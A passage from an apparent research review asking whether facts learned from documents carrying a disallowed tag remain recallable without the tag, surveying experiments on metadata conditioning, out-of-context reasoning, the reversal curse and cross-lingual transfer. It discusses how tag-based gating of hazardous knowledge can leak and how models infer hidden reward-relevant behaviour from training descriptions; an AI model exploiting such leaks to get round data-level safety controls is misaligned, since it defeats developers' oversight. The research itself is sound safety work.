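The second model was trained only on pages with their addresses, so it gives the purest test of transfer. A filtered counterpart would have had no training data, so it would guess and score roughly 30% on these tests. The transfer score is therefore about (50.3 − 30) / (55.7 − 30) ≈ 0.8.

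The shortfall is very uneven. More than three-quarters of it comes from CommonsenseQA, where the score fell from 64.8 to 37.2, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions where it fell from 42.7 to 28.8. On ARC-Easy, which has simpler science questions, the score fell by only 2.7 points from 75.1. If the model had lost knowledge, its scores would probably have fallen more evenly. Perhaps it had trouble with the form of some questions when the address was missing, but the researchers didn't investigate this.

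The final phase more than closed the gap. MeCo's score of 56.7 equalled that of a plain model trained on 240 billion tokens, 50% more than MeCo used. But the final phase could have helped in two ways, and this result doesn't separate them. The phase used new pages, so the model learned new things directly from untagged text. It also gave the model practice at predicting text without an address, which may have made earlier knowledge easier to retrieve.

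The new pages can't account for the whole score, because the plain model averaged only 48.7 after its first 16 billion tokens, the length of MeCo's final phase. If we use 48.7 as the filtered model's score, the transfer score is (56.7 − 48.7) / (55.7 − 48.7) ≈ 1.14. A model that completed a full training run on those pages alone would do better than 48.7, but any filtered-model score below 55.7 still gives a transfer score above 1.

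That is good evidence that general knowledge transfers, but not that a fact like Tvedal's birthplace would. The tests cover things that web pages mention repeatedly, both before and after the addresses are removed, and pages from one site can appear in both phases. A developer who tagged the whole gossip site would never train the model on any of its pages without the tag. The untagged phase might still help the model retrieve tagged facts in general, as the experiments on retrieving components suggest, but these benchmarks can't detect that.

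The label also still had some effect on answers after the final phase. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA without an address and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site. With the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, it scored 53.6. So the model answered some questions correctly only with a suitable label, which is partial gating on a test of knowledge. Training with random strings gave the same average score as training with real addresses, 56.7, apparently because the labels only needed to show which pages belonged together.

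Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce MeCo's advantage in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, which used different training data and test software. Their MeCo model averaged 46.7 on nine tests, the same as their plain model. They found a gain when they attached full URLs to 90% of the text and mixed the other 10%, without URLs, throughout training.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) used the same mixture to compare labels of different detail, testing each model with an empty label. The plain model averaged 46.7. Training with a three-level quality score gave an average of 46.6, and training with 576 categories of topic and format gave 46.7. More detailed versions of both labels reached 47.3. A disallowed tag applies to thousands of documents, so it resembles the coarse labels, which barely changed average untagged performance.

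The benchmarks still can't separate the effect of training with a label from the effect of missing it at test time. *MAPLE* (2026) tried all four combinations of training and testing with and without labels, on text from particular continents. Models with labels at both stages predicted new text best. Models with labels only in training did worse, but still better than models that never had labels. Removing the label at test time therefore cancelled only part of the gain from training with it.

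### Tags that change what gets stored

A tag can affect how much knowledge a model stores, as well as whether the model can retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this in a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of invented people and counting knowledge in bits. For example, a birthplace drawn from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when it appeared 100 times.

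They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people. These people appeared less than once each on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. The table compares the useful knowledge stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures without junk.

| Training text | Exposures to each useful fact | Relative amount stored |
|---|---|---|
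| Useful text only | 100 | 1 |
| With junk | 100 | as little as 0.05 |
| With junk | 300 | 0.33 |
| With junk | 600 | 0.67 |
| With junk | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| With junk, and a token marking the useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| With junk, and a token marking the useful text | 300 | 1 |

Adding one token to the start of each useful biography therefore reversed a tenfold loss. The model was not told that the token marked useful text, so it must have learned this from the data. Junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people did no damage.

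A plausible explanation is that a training step on a junk biography disturbs the weights that store other people's facts. Once the model can tell junk from useful text, it can learn to make vague predictions for junk, so the gradients from junk overlap less with those from useful facts.

The researchers mention in a footnote that the result also holds when a single token marks the junk instead. They thought this impractical because junk comes from many different sites. A developer who runs a classifier over the training data can avoid that problem by giving the same tag to every document the classifier identifies as unwanted, wherever it comes from.

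Tags could therefore raise or lower the transfer score without changing how well the model can access what it has stored. If few facts on the gossip site recur, the tag might lead the model to store fewer of them, and the score would fall. If the site's facts recur often and the untagged text is full of junk, the tag might help the model store more of them, and the score could go above 1. The junk experiment measured only the amount stored and did not test whether the model can use a marked fact when the token is missing.

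The damage from junk may also shrink as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on raw web text with models trained on filtered versions of it. At 15 million weights, the raw text seemed unlikely ever to beat most of the filtered versions. Larger models eventually did better when trained on the raw text, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. In the table above, longer training also repaired most of the damage without a tag. A tag's effect on storage may therefore matter most for small or briefly trained models and for facts that come up rarely.

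### When the model has to guess the missing label

The main evidence against easy transfer comes from *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on strings from artificial grammars. Each string begins as a single symbol. Rules replace it with two or three new symbols, then replace each of those in the same way, for five rounds in total. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 2⁵ = 32 grammars.

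A label in front of the string could state which set of rules applied in the first round, the first three rounds, or all five. Half of the training strings had this label. The other half and every test prompt had blank placeholders instead. At test time, the model received the start of a string and had to complete it grammatically. The table gives the share of correct completions.

| Rounds described by the label in training | 1-symbol prompt | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
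|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given five symbols, models trained without labels completed 81% of strings correctly, and models trained with full labels completed none. Given 25 symbols, the two did equally well. The models trained with labels had clearly learned the grammars, but they needed more symbols to use them without a label.

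Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(continuation | prompt, label) × p(label | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible labels. The first factor is the skill, and the second is the model's prediction of the missing label. A model that often receives the label during training is trained a lot on the skill but less on predicting the label. The label is easy to predict from a long prompt but not from a short one.

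To test the explanation, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the label from the network's activations. After five symbols, the classifiers performed at chance on models trained with three- or five-round labels and considerably above chance on models trained without labels. The difference had largely disappeared after 50 to 100 symbols.

The same formula can be applied to Tvedal. Suppose the model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.98 for text from the gossip site and 0.10 for other text, and let q be the probability it assigns to the gossip site. Then

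p(Bergen) = 0.98q + 0.10(1 − q)

which is 0.14 at q = 0.05 and 0.89 at q = 0.9. Tvedal's name appears only on the gossip site, so even a short question contains a strong clue to the missing tag. If the model uses that clue, the birthplace transfers. The sneer should then come back too, but mainly in answers about the site's own chemists.

However, a disallowed tag may make this guess less likely. In the grammar experiment, the label was missing from half the strings at random, so a missing label gave no information about the grammar. But if a developer tags every page of the gossip site, a missing tag is evidence that a text comes from somewhere else. A model that learns this would keep q low despite the name.

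It also matters whether training teaches the model to predict the tag from the text. A tag at the top of a document has no text before it to predict it from, and many experiments also leave it out of the loss. The markers used by Korbak and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues mostly come after some text, and the loss includes them, so training directly teaches their models to recognise unwanted material.

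The score of zero probably exaggerates the failure. Without labels in the prompt, all the models predicted the next symbol of real strings almost equally well, with losses that differed by no more than 0.0005 at each position the researchers checked. The researchers suggest that better predictions for a known label offset worse guesses about the label, but it would be a coincidence if these effects canceled so precisely at every position.

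The way the models generated their completions may be part of the reason. A model that always picks the most probable symbol produces only one completion per prompt, and a single bad choice can ruin it even if the probabilities are nearly right. A small difference in what the models learned could therefore cause a large difference in their completions. The results for one-symbol prompts fit this explanation. The plain model also scored zero there, and the 0.20 in the table has a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what five runs would give if one scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The classifier results still support the idea that short prompts leave the label unclear, although a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

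Results with real text fit the same pattern. The model that Fan and colleagues trained with addresses averaged 47.8 when each prompt contained five worked examples and 46.9 without examples. The plain model averaged 46.7 in both cases. The model trained with addresses therefore did at least as well as the plain one, with no collapse like that in the grammar experiment. Longer prompts may help the model infer the kind of page, but worked examples also show the form of the answer, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

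In the later study, Fan and colleagues found that classifiers could predict a document's topic more accurately from the activations of models trained with labels, even when the label was empty at test time. This appears to contradict the grammar experiment, but the classifiers used activations from as late as the hundredth token, by which point the difference between the grammar models had mostly disappeared. The topic of natural text also becomes clear much sooner than the grammar of a string of arbitrary symbols.

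A developer can train a model to fill in the missing label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built models that receive a description of the coming passage through a separate channel. The models also learn to predict that description from the text so far, and they use their own prediction when nobody supplies one. A developer who wants gating would need to prevent the model from guessing the disallowed tag in this way. Castillo and colleagues point out that a few sentences in the style of a discussion forum can shift an ordinary language model's whole output towards that style. An untagged prompt written in the gossip site's sneering tone might likewise lead the model to draw on the rest of what it learned from that site.

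### Comparisons with filtering

Two studies from 2026 come close, in different ways, to the three-model comparison behind the transfer score.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe documents throughout. For the others, they added the rewritten documents and refusals of Maini and colleagues, starting at the beginning of training, after 20% or after 60%. They ran the experiment both with and without the warning marker.

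On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained only on safe documents got 6.0% right. The model that received the extra material from the start got 12.7%, and the one that received it after 20% of training got 10.0%. So the unwanted documents contained facts that the filtered model lacked, and the other models could use at least some of those facts to answer ordinary questions. The marker may have played no part in this, because a rewritten document can state a fact in safe text without a marker. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the original documents, which would have given an upper reference score.

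In the same study, simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that had received the extra material early, especially when it included the marker. If cleaner separation strengthens the tag's signal (α in the two-weight model), tagging from the start of pretraining could confine knowledge to tagged prompts more than tagging in fine-tuning does. Sam and colleagues measured safety and general ability, so they didn't test this.

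*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to produce gating on purpose. The researchers continued pre-training an existing model on text with both harmful and legitimate uses, marking sentences with a special token so that the model would express the hazardous knowledge only when the token was present. They varied how much of the text carried the token. The best results on their main measure came with some marking in pre-training, rather than with the token only in fine-tuning.

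Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much of the gating comes from the tagged text itself. If the fine-tuning examples include untagged questions that the model should decline, they provide the contradiction that the tagged biographies lack, and theory predicts gating when that contradiction is present. Testing the model on untagged questions before fine-tuning would show whether the tagged text alone had confined any of the knowledge to tagged prompts.

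## Facts learned in one form and used in another

An untagged question about Tvedal lacks the tag that the biography had, and it asks for a fact that the biography stated in the middle of a page. Several groups have studied this change in form by itself. They train a model on text in one form and test it in another, with the same weights and no disallowed tag, so their results show how often a model would fail to answer even if a tag had no effect.

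Some of these tests also require reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a language model reaches a conclusion through inference that doesn't appear in its context. The inference may happen during training or inside the network as the model answers.

### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German, and another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training text never showed these chatbots answering anything. The researchers gave the model a question in English, asked how Pangolin would respond, and checked whether the reply was in German.

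When each description was one sentence repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion weights) did the right task at most 6% of the time. The original model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When 300 paraphrases of each description replaced the copies, the score rose to 17%.

Another version of the training data included three more chatbots, each with a description and 50 example conversations meant to show the model how to follow a description. The examples did not help without paraphrases. With both paraphrases and examples, accuracy rose with model size, from 10% in the smallest GPT-3 model to 37% in the largest. Diluting the training data with ordinary web text lowered accuracy only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the total.

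The 37% is an average over very different tasks. The largest model always succeeded at playing the chatbot that says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", and it gave the right calling code about 60% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. It had learned the descriptions, since even the smallest models could recall them in response to new prompts. Its average also varied with the form of the prompt, from 42% when the prompt imitated the example conversations to 19% when it imitated Python code.

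Models did even worse when they had to combine facts from two documents. The researchers added documents saying that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, then asked how Latent's assistant would respond. The best model did the right task 9% of the time.

Low scores like these can understate what a model has learned. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own outputs. The model wrote film reviews as Pangolin and earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt never mentioned German. After 500 steps, models fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while models fine-tuned on the same data without those descriptions never discovered the larger reward. A model that rarely uses tagged material could therefore start using it more if further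 training happens to reward doing so.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the inference in the opposite direction, from behaviour to name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots. They then gave the models a conversation in which the assistant had already replied several times in German, and asked the assistant its name. GPT-4o answered Pangolin, the name of the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when the conversation contained no earlier replies.

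GPT-4o failed to name the other two chatbots. One gives wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and the other, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. Seeing Axolotl's replies made GPT-4o less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini failed on all three chatbots, although both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. The only success was therefore with a chatbot whose name GPT-4o already tended to give.

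A second experiment gave firmer evidence that the descriptions had an effect. The researchers fine-tuned the models in seven stages, each using replies with a higher share of words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o reached an average of 50% of words beginning with vowels after four stages if it had first learned the descriptions, and after seven if it had not. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

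### A city inferred from distances

The chatbot experiments always included a document that stated the fact, but Treutlein and colleagues (2024) left such documents out in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five cities codenames, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and compass directions between these and other cities. In one training example, City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and in another it is north of Kinshasa.

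One distance places the codenamed city somewhere on a circle around the known city. Two such circles usually cross at two points, so a third distance is needed to tell which is right. The researchers made the problem harder by adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances, rounding the results, and using only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each codename appeared in about 5,000 examples.

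When asked which city a codename stood for, with no options to choose from, the models were right 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned the five cities but not which codename belonged to each would score 20%. When given five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right local dish an average probability of 57%. For Paris, a model has to identify the city from the distances and then connect it to French food, and the training examples mention neither Paris nor French food.

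The inference probably happened during training. The original model did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and asked the same questions without letting it reason in writing. A model that can't identify Paris when the distances are in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them as it answers. More likely, fine-tuning gradually linked the codename to Paris. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a single vector added at a codename can carry this kind of knowledge.

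The method also worked when each example carried very little information. In another task, each example showed one toss of a coin, and the models had to tell whether the coin favoured one side 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The probabilities the models assigned to the two options were enough to identify which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

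These abilities were unreliable, however. The models struggled to state more complicated mathematical functions they had learned from examples, and prior expectations could override the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, they tended to answer Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

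Treutlein and colleagues present this as a problem for filtering, since clues can remain in the allowed documents. If every clue is tagged instead, the model might still infer the fact during training and associate it with the name, but nobody has tested whether it could then use that fact when the prompt lacks the tag.

### Memorised facts that questions cannot reach

The clearest failures come from Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography with their birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half, whom the models had seen only in biographies.

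| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies each, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording each, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies each, random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography each, fixed order, with the questions about half of the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

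In the first row, the model predicted the facts in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, so it had memorised them. Most of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. The model gave these correctly 33% of the time. The problem remained with a model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, and with all of the many fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

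To find out how the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's activations at successive points in the biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the classifier was right at most about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where it became almost perfect. The model had linked the employer to the facts that came before it in the text and could not retrieve it from the name alone.

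By the middle of a biography, a model can identify the person from the earlier facts without using the name. There were 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birthplaces, or 13.4 million combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people would share both with anyone else. A question, however, supplies only the name.

Rewording and shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut. When the employer comes first, the name is the only cue to it, and the five biographies share little else that would identify the person. With both kinds of variation, the classifier could identify all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

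When questions were mixed into the training text, the model first learned the answers for the people in the questions, then used that knowledge to help memorise their biographies, and only later learned to answer questions about everyone else. Questions made up 80% of the text, and a smaller share worked less well, so the 86.6% result may not hold in ordinary pretraining.

Varying some people's biographies also improved the model's answers about people whose biographies did not vary. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, while the original people kept their single shuffled biography. After the model was fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities, its accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by another language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

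Weight sharing explains why this can happen. To predict the celebrities' varied biographies, the model has to learn to store facts under a person's name, and it uses the same weights to process everyone else's. The classifier results support this, because adding celebrities to the training data let the classifiers extract the other people's facts earlier in the biography. Adding Wikipedia and books instead improved the model's English but did not enable it to answer the questions. Celebrity biographies helped less when their format differed from the other people's.

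### The reversal curse

A model that has stored a fact under a name may be able to recall it only when given that name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. The name always came first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for others.

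| Order in training | Correct answers, same order | Correct answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model that had learned that Barrington directed the film could not name Barrington when asked who directed it. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, but they all put the name before the description. Larger models did no better, nor did models trained on a larger dataset or models that also trained on other celebrities' facts in both orders.

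The model could reverse a statement that was in its prompt, so the failure came from a missing link in the weights rather than from the logic. Training on the sentence about Barrington adjusts the weights so that her name leads to the film, but answering the reverse question requires a link from the film to her name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training on one direction leaves the right answer in the other direction with the same logit as every wrong one. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues' influence results for reversed facts. Training on one prompt may therefore do nothing for another, even when both use the same weights and mention the same people.

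In one exception, models that Treutlein and colleagues trained to predict a function's output from its input could also work out the input from the output. The researchers suggest that the models could already invert simple functions, so they only needed to identify the function. A model can't use a general skill like this to work out an arbitrary invented name from a film.

Changing how a model trains also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, on a set of reversed facts. GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none, but a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly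 improved performance on reversed questions. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models were almost equally accurate in both directions once the training data included both orders.

These methods may work by giving the model a second fact to store. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models could answer reversed questions only if training had at some point required them to predict the name. The models' internal representations suggested that they stored the two directions separately, with little sign of a single fact they could use in both.

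The gap is smaller in recent large models. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about real celebrities, it named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which used different questions, reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested, and they were easier for nine. The reversed facts were therefore in the weights, and the models had trouble only with producing them when given no answers to choose from.

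This is consistent with the fine-tuning result, because the web states many facts about well-known people in both orders, while GPT-3 was fine-tuned on each invented fact in only one. A model that gives the right name no more probability than a random one would presumably fail a multiple-choice test too.

### Removing a tag compared with changing the form

Removing a tag is a much smaller change than any of these. Without RESTRICTED, the words "Ingrid Tvedal was born in" still match the training text exactly, with the name before the birthplace. A question about her changes the wording, and a reversed question changes which part of the fact the model has to produce. Since models can answer more than 95% of questions in a new form after sufficiently varied training, removing one word should not by itself prevent the model from recalling the fact.

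However, testers usually remove the tag and change the form at the same time. Suppose the gossip site has one page about each chemist, all in the same layout. The plain model might then answer only 10% of questions correctly, the tag-trained model 9% and the filtered model 5%. A developer who looked only at the 9% would conclude that the tag had worked, even though the transfer score is (9 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.8. Asking the models to complete the site's own sentences, with and without the tag, would isolate the tag's effect.

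The same reasoning suggests that a tagged fact will be easiest to use without the tag if many pages on the site state it in different words. The model is then likely to store the fact under the chemist's name, which is also in the untagged question. A fact from a single page may be hard to use in any context. Biographies of other people in the allowed data could also teach the model to store facts under names, as the celebrities did, if they resemble the site's pages closely enough.

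But none of these experiments used a tag to separate two contexts. Berglund and colleagues came closest when they put the name of a news source before each chatbot description, but they were testing which source the model would rely on. When a developer tags a whole site, the tag predicts the site's sneering tone and subject matter, so detecting it helps the model predict the text. The format experiments had no comparable cue, so success across formats is only indirect evidence for transfer from tagged documents. Slocum and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because their models usually kept to a false claim without the marker.

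Rewording and shuffling the documents stop the model from relying on neighbouring facts, because those facts move around, but the tag stays in every version. A shared tag can't identify Tvedal, but a different tag for each chemist would identify her as well as her name does. The model could then link her birthplace to the tag, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models linked employers to earlier facts. Individual tags might therefore be better than a shared one at limiting recall to prompts that contain the tag, though none of these experiments tried them.

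## Facts learned in one language and requested in another

Every training document is already labeled by its language. Asking in Japanese for a fact that the web states only in German is like asking for a fact from the tagged biographies, such as one about Tvedal, without the tag. Researchers have measured this kind of transfer between languages in models of many sizes, including large commercial ones.

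Changing the language also replaces nearly every word and often changes the spelling of names, so a failure to recall the fact may have little to do with the label itself. Experiments with invented languages can test these changes separately.

### Two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on facts about the city and year in which invented people were born and died. Each of the two "languages" was a set of sentence templates made of random words, and the two sets shared no words. Names, cities and years were spelled the same in both languages. Most of the models had about 2 million weights in six layers.

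Most facts appeared in only one language. The researchers varied the share of parallel facts, which appeared in both, from zero to 30%. For each single-language fact, they held back at least one template in the same language and tested the model on it. They then tested the fact in the other language's templates, which had appeared in training but never with that fact.

Recall was above 99% in the original language but ranged from about 40% to 100% in the other, and a model's score in the first did not predict its score in the second. The models could still recall the facts when a request was reworded in the same language, so this failure is different from memorising a biography and being unable to answer questions about it.

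Recall also varied by type of fact. One model gave every birth year correctly in the other language but not every city, although it recalled both perfectly in the original language. Chance may explain part of this. There were 100 cities but only 20 birth years, so in a dataset of 1,000 people an average city has 10 births and an average year has 50. Ten births can easily split seven to three between the languages, but 50 would rarely split 35 to 15. The language is therefore a better clue to the city than to the year, and such clues mattered a great deal.

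### Measuring whether the languages share representations

Blum and colleagues compared the models' activations at the last word before the answer. In models that transferred poorly, the activations went through an early phase, around checkpoint 564, when they grouped by language more than by meaning. During this phase, the activations for a sentence about a birth in Bern were more similar to those for other sentences in the same language than to those for a sentence in the other language about a birth in Bern.

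The unification score turns this into a number. For each parallel fact, it compares the similarity between sentences in different languages with the similarity between sentences in the same language:

unification score = average over facts of (similarity across languages / similarity within a language)

Similarity is measured as cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If sentences stating a fact have a similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the fact contributes 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. A score near 1 means the model represents the fact much the same way in both languages.

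Across training runs, the score correlated with recall in the other language at 0.97. When the researchers calculated it from gradients instead of activations, the correlation was 0.94, so models tended to transfer more when the two languages had more similar gradients. The gradient version is close to a direct test of the gradient overlap theory, because cosine similarity measures the overlap between two gradients regardless of their lengths.

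The correlation alone doesn't prove that unified representations cause transfer. Adding parallel facts increases both unification and transfer, and much of the variation between runs came from differences in the share of parallel facts. The unification score also starts near 1 in an untrained network, which represents everything alike, so it is informative only once the model has learned the facts. The researchers therefore multiplied the score by accuracy in the original language when choosing among checkpoints.

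### Informative labels and extractable labels

A label is informative if it helps to predict the content. Suppose that half of the sentences are in each language and that every birthplace is either Madrid or Bern. If Madrid makes up 80% of the birthplaces in one language and 20% in the other, a model that predicts the birthplace from the language alone can reach an average loss of 0.50. Without the language, the lowest average loss it can reach is 0.69. If both cities are equally common in both languages, using the language doesn't lower the loss.

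A model that has memorised each person's birthplace no longer needs this clue. Early in training, though, the clue helps a lot for how little the model has to learn. For the same reason, a model fine-tuned on medical textbooks should learn to expect medicine before it learns the individual facts. Blum and colleagues connect this to earlier theory in which networks first learn the features that explain the most variation.

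To test the idea, they took a dataset in which few facts appeared in both languages and added the same new facts in two ways. In the balanced version, they distributed the new facts so that each city and year became equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they added each fact in whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. Recall in the other language was consistently worst with the imbalanced data. Balancing the data improved recall even when no fact appeared in both languages.

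A label is extractable if the network can easily detect it. In the standard setup, each word was one token, and every template word identified the language. The researchers made detection harder by splitting the text into single characters, so a model had to read several to recognise the language. They trained one set of character models with all templates in lower case and another with one language in capitals. The two sets differed only in how easy it was to tell the languages apart, and the all-lower-case models recalled more facts that were learned in one language and requested in the other. The all-lower-case models also did better than the models with whole-word tokens, although those differed in more than extractability.

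Using more templates also helped substantially in a version where no single word revealed the language. In that version, a model has to learn which templates belong together before it can use the language as a clue. Ten times as many facts did not help, and neither did ten times as much training. Making the model ten times larger or smaller made no substantial difference.

A likely reason that early separation persists is that training stops producing errors that could undo it. Once a model recalls a fact in its original language, the loss on that fact is almost zero, and no training sentence requires recalling it in the other language. The same happens in the two-weight model. The separation can still weaken. In an imbalanced model, the share of variation in the activations explained by language rose quickly and later fell, but it remained larger than in a balanced model.

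### What this predicts for a tag

A model can easily detect a tag such as RESTRICTED, but how much the tag helps it predict the text depends on which documents carry it. The tag predicts the gossip site's sneering tone very well, but if the site covers chemists from the same places as everyone else, the tag barely helps predict whether a particular chemist comes from Bergen. If a developer tags everything written about a family of poisons, however, the names of the compounds may appear only in tagged text, and the tag becomes a strong clue to the answers themselves. By this account, a model is more likely to develop separate representations for a subject that the developer has tagged in full than for a site whose subjects also appear elsewhere.

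The words after the tag make unification more likely. In a tagged biography, the words before "Bergen" are the same ones that millions of untagged documents use, so a tag that is easy to detect at the top of the page may be only weakly represented by the time the model reaches them. In the invented languages, by contrast, the model read language-specific words right up to the answer.

Evidence from larger models suggests that shared vocabulary matters. Blum and colleagues measured how much vocabulary English shares with other languages in four recent open models, and how consistently each model answered factual questions in English and the other language. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.69, ranging from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. Languages that share an alphabet with English also tend to share other things with it, so vocabulary may not explain all of the correlation.

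Tagging can also produce a counterpart to parallel facts. If the developer's classifier misses some of the site's pages, facts about those chemists may appear both with and without the tag. In the invented languages, more parallel facts helped the model recall other facts it had seen in only one language. Tagging mistakes could therefore help the model recall facts about chemists whose pages all carry the tag.

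A developer who wanted a model to recall facts only when the tag is present could try repeating the tag throughout each document, as Maini and colleagues did with their warning marker. Every passage would then carry a sign of its source, as every passage in a foreign language does. Maini and colleagues didn't measure whether this made facts harder to recall without the marker.

Unlike real languages, the invented languages had no grammar, and the tests covered only single facts, not conclusions drawn from several. The invented languages also shared the spelling of names and cities, which makes them more like tags than most real languages are but removes one of the main difficulties of recalling a fact in another language.

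### English facts in Persian

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested two real languages, English and Persian, which share neither a script nor much vocabulary. They took a 572-million-weight model trained on English and continued training it on 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting. In some versions, they first removed the evidence for 500 chosen facts from the Persian text.

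Each test offered the correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. For a person's place of death, for example, the wrong answers were cities in the region that the person's name suggested. The model's choice was the answer for which it gave the whole sentence the highest probability. The table gives accuracy in Persian, first for all the facts and then separately for those the same model got right in English and those it got wrong.

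| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Everything | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Without a similar number of unrelated sentences | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

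The fourth row is the main test of transfer because that model was never trained on the subject in Persian. Its Persian accuracy was 15.5 percentage points higher on facts it answered correctly in English than on those it got wrong, compared with a difference of only 3.4 points for the model without any Persian training. Some knowledge therefore transferred from English to Persian, but most did not, since the model correctly answered in Persian only 39.9% of the facts it got right in English. That figure somewhat understates recall of the facts it had learned, because some of the correct English answers must have been lucky guesses.

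We can calculate a rough equivalent of the transfer score. Taking the English-only model as the filtered one and the model with all the Persian text as the plain one gives

(32.4 − 26.0) / (46.6 − 26.0) = 6.4 / 20.6 ≈ 0.31

Neither reference model is quite the right comparison, because the English-only model had never learned Persian and the model trained on all the text had seen many of the facts in both languages. Each accuracy also has a standard error of about two points, because there were only 500 facts.

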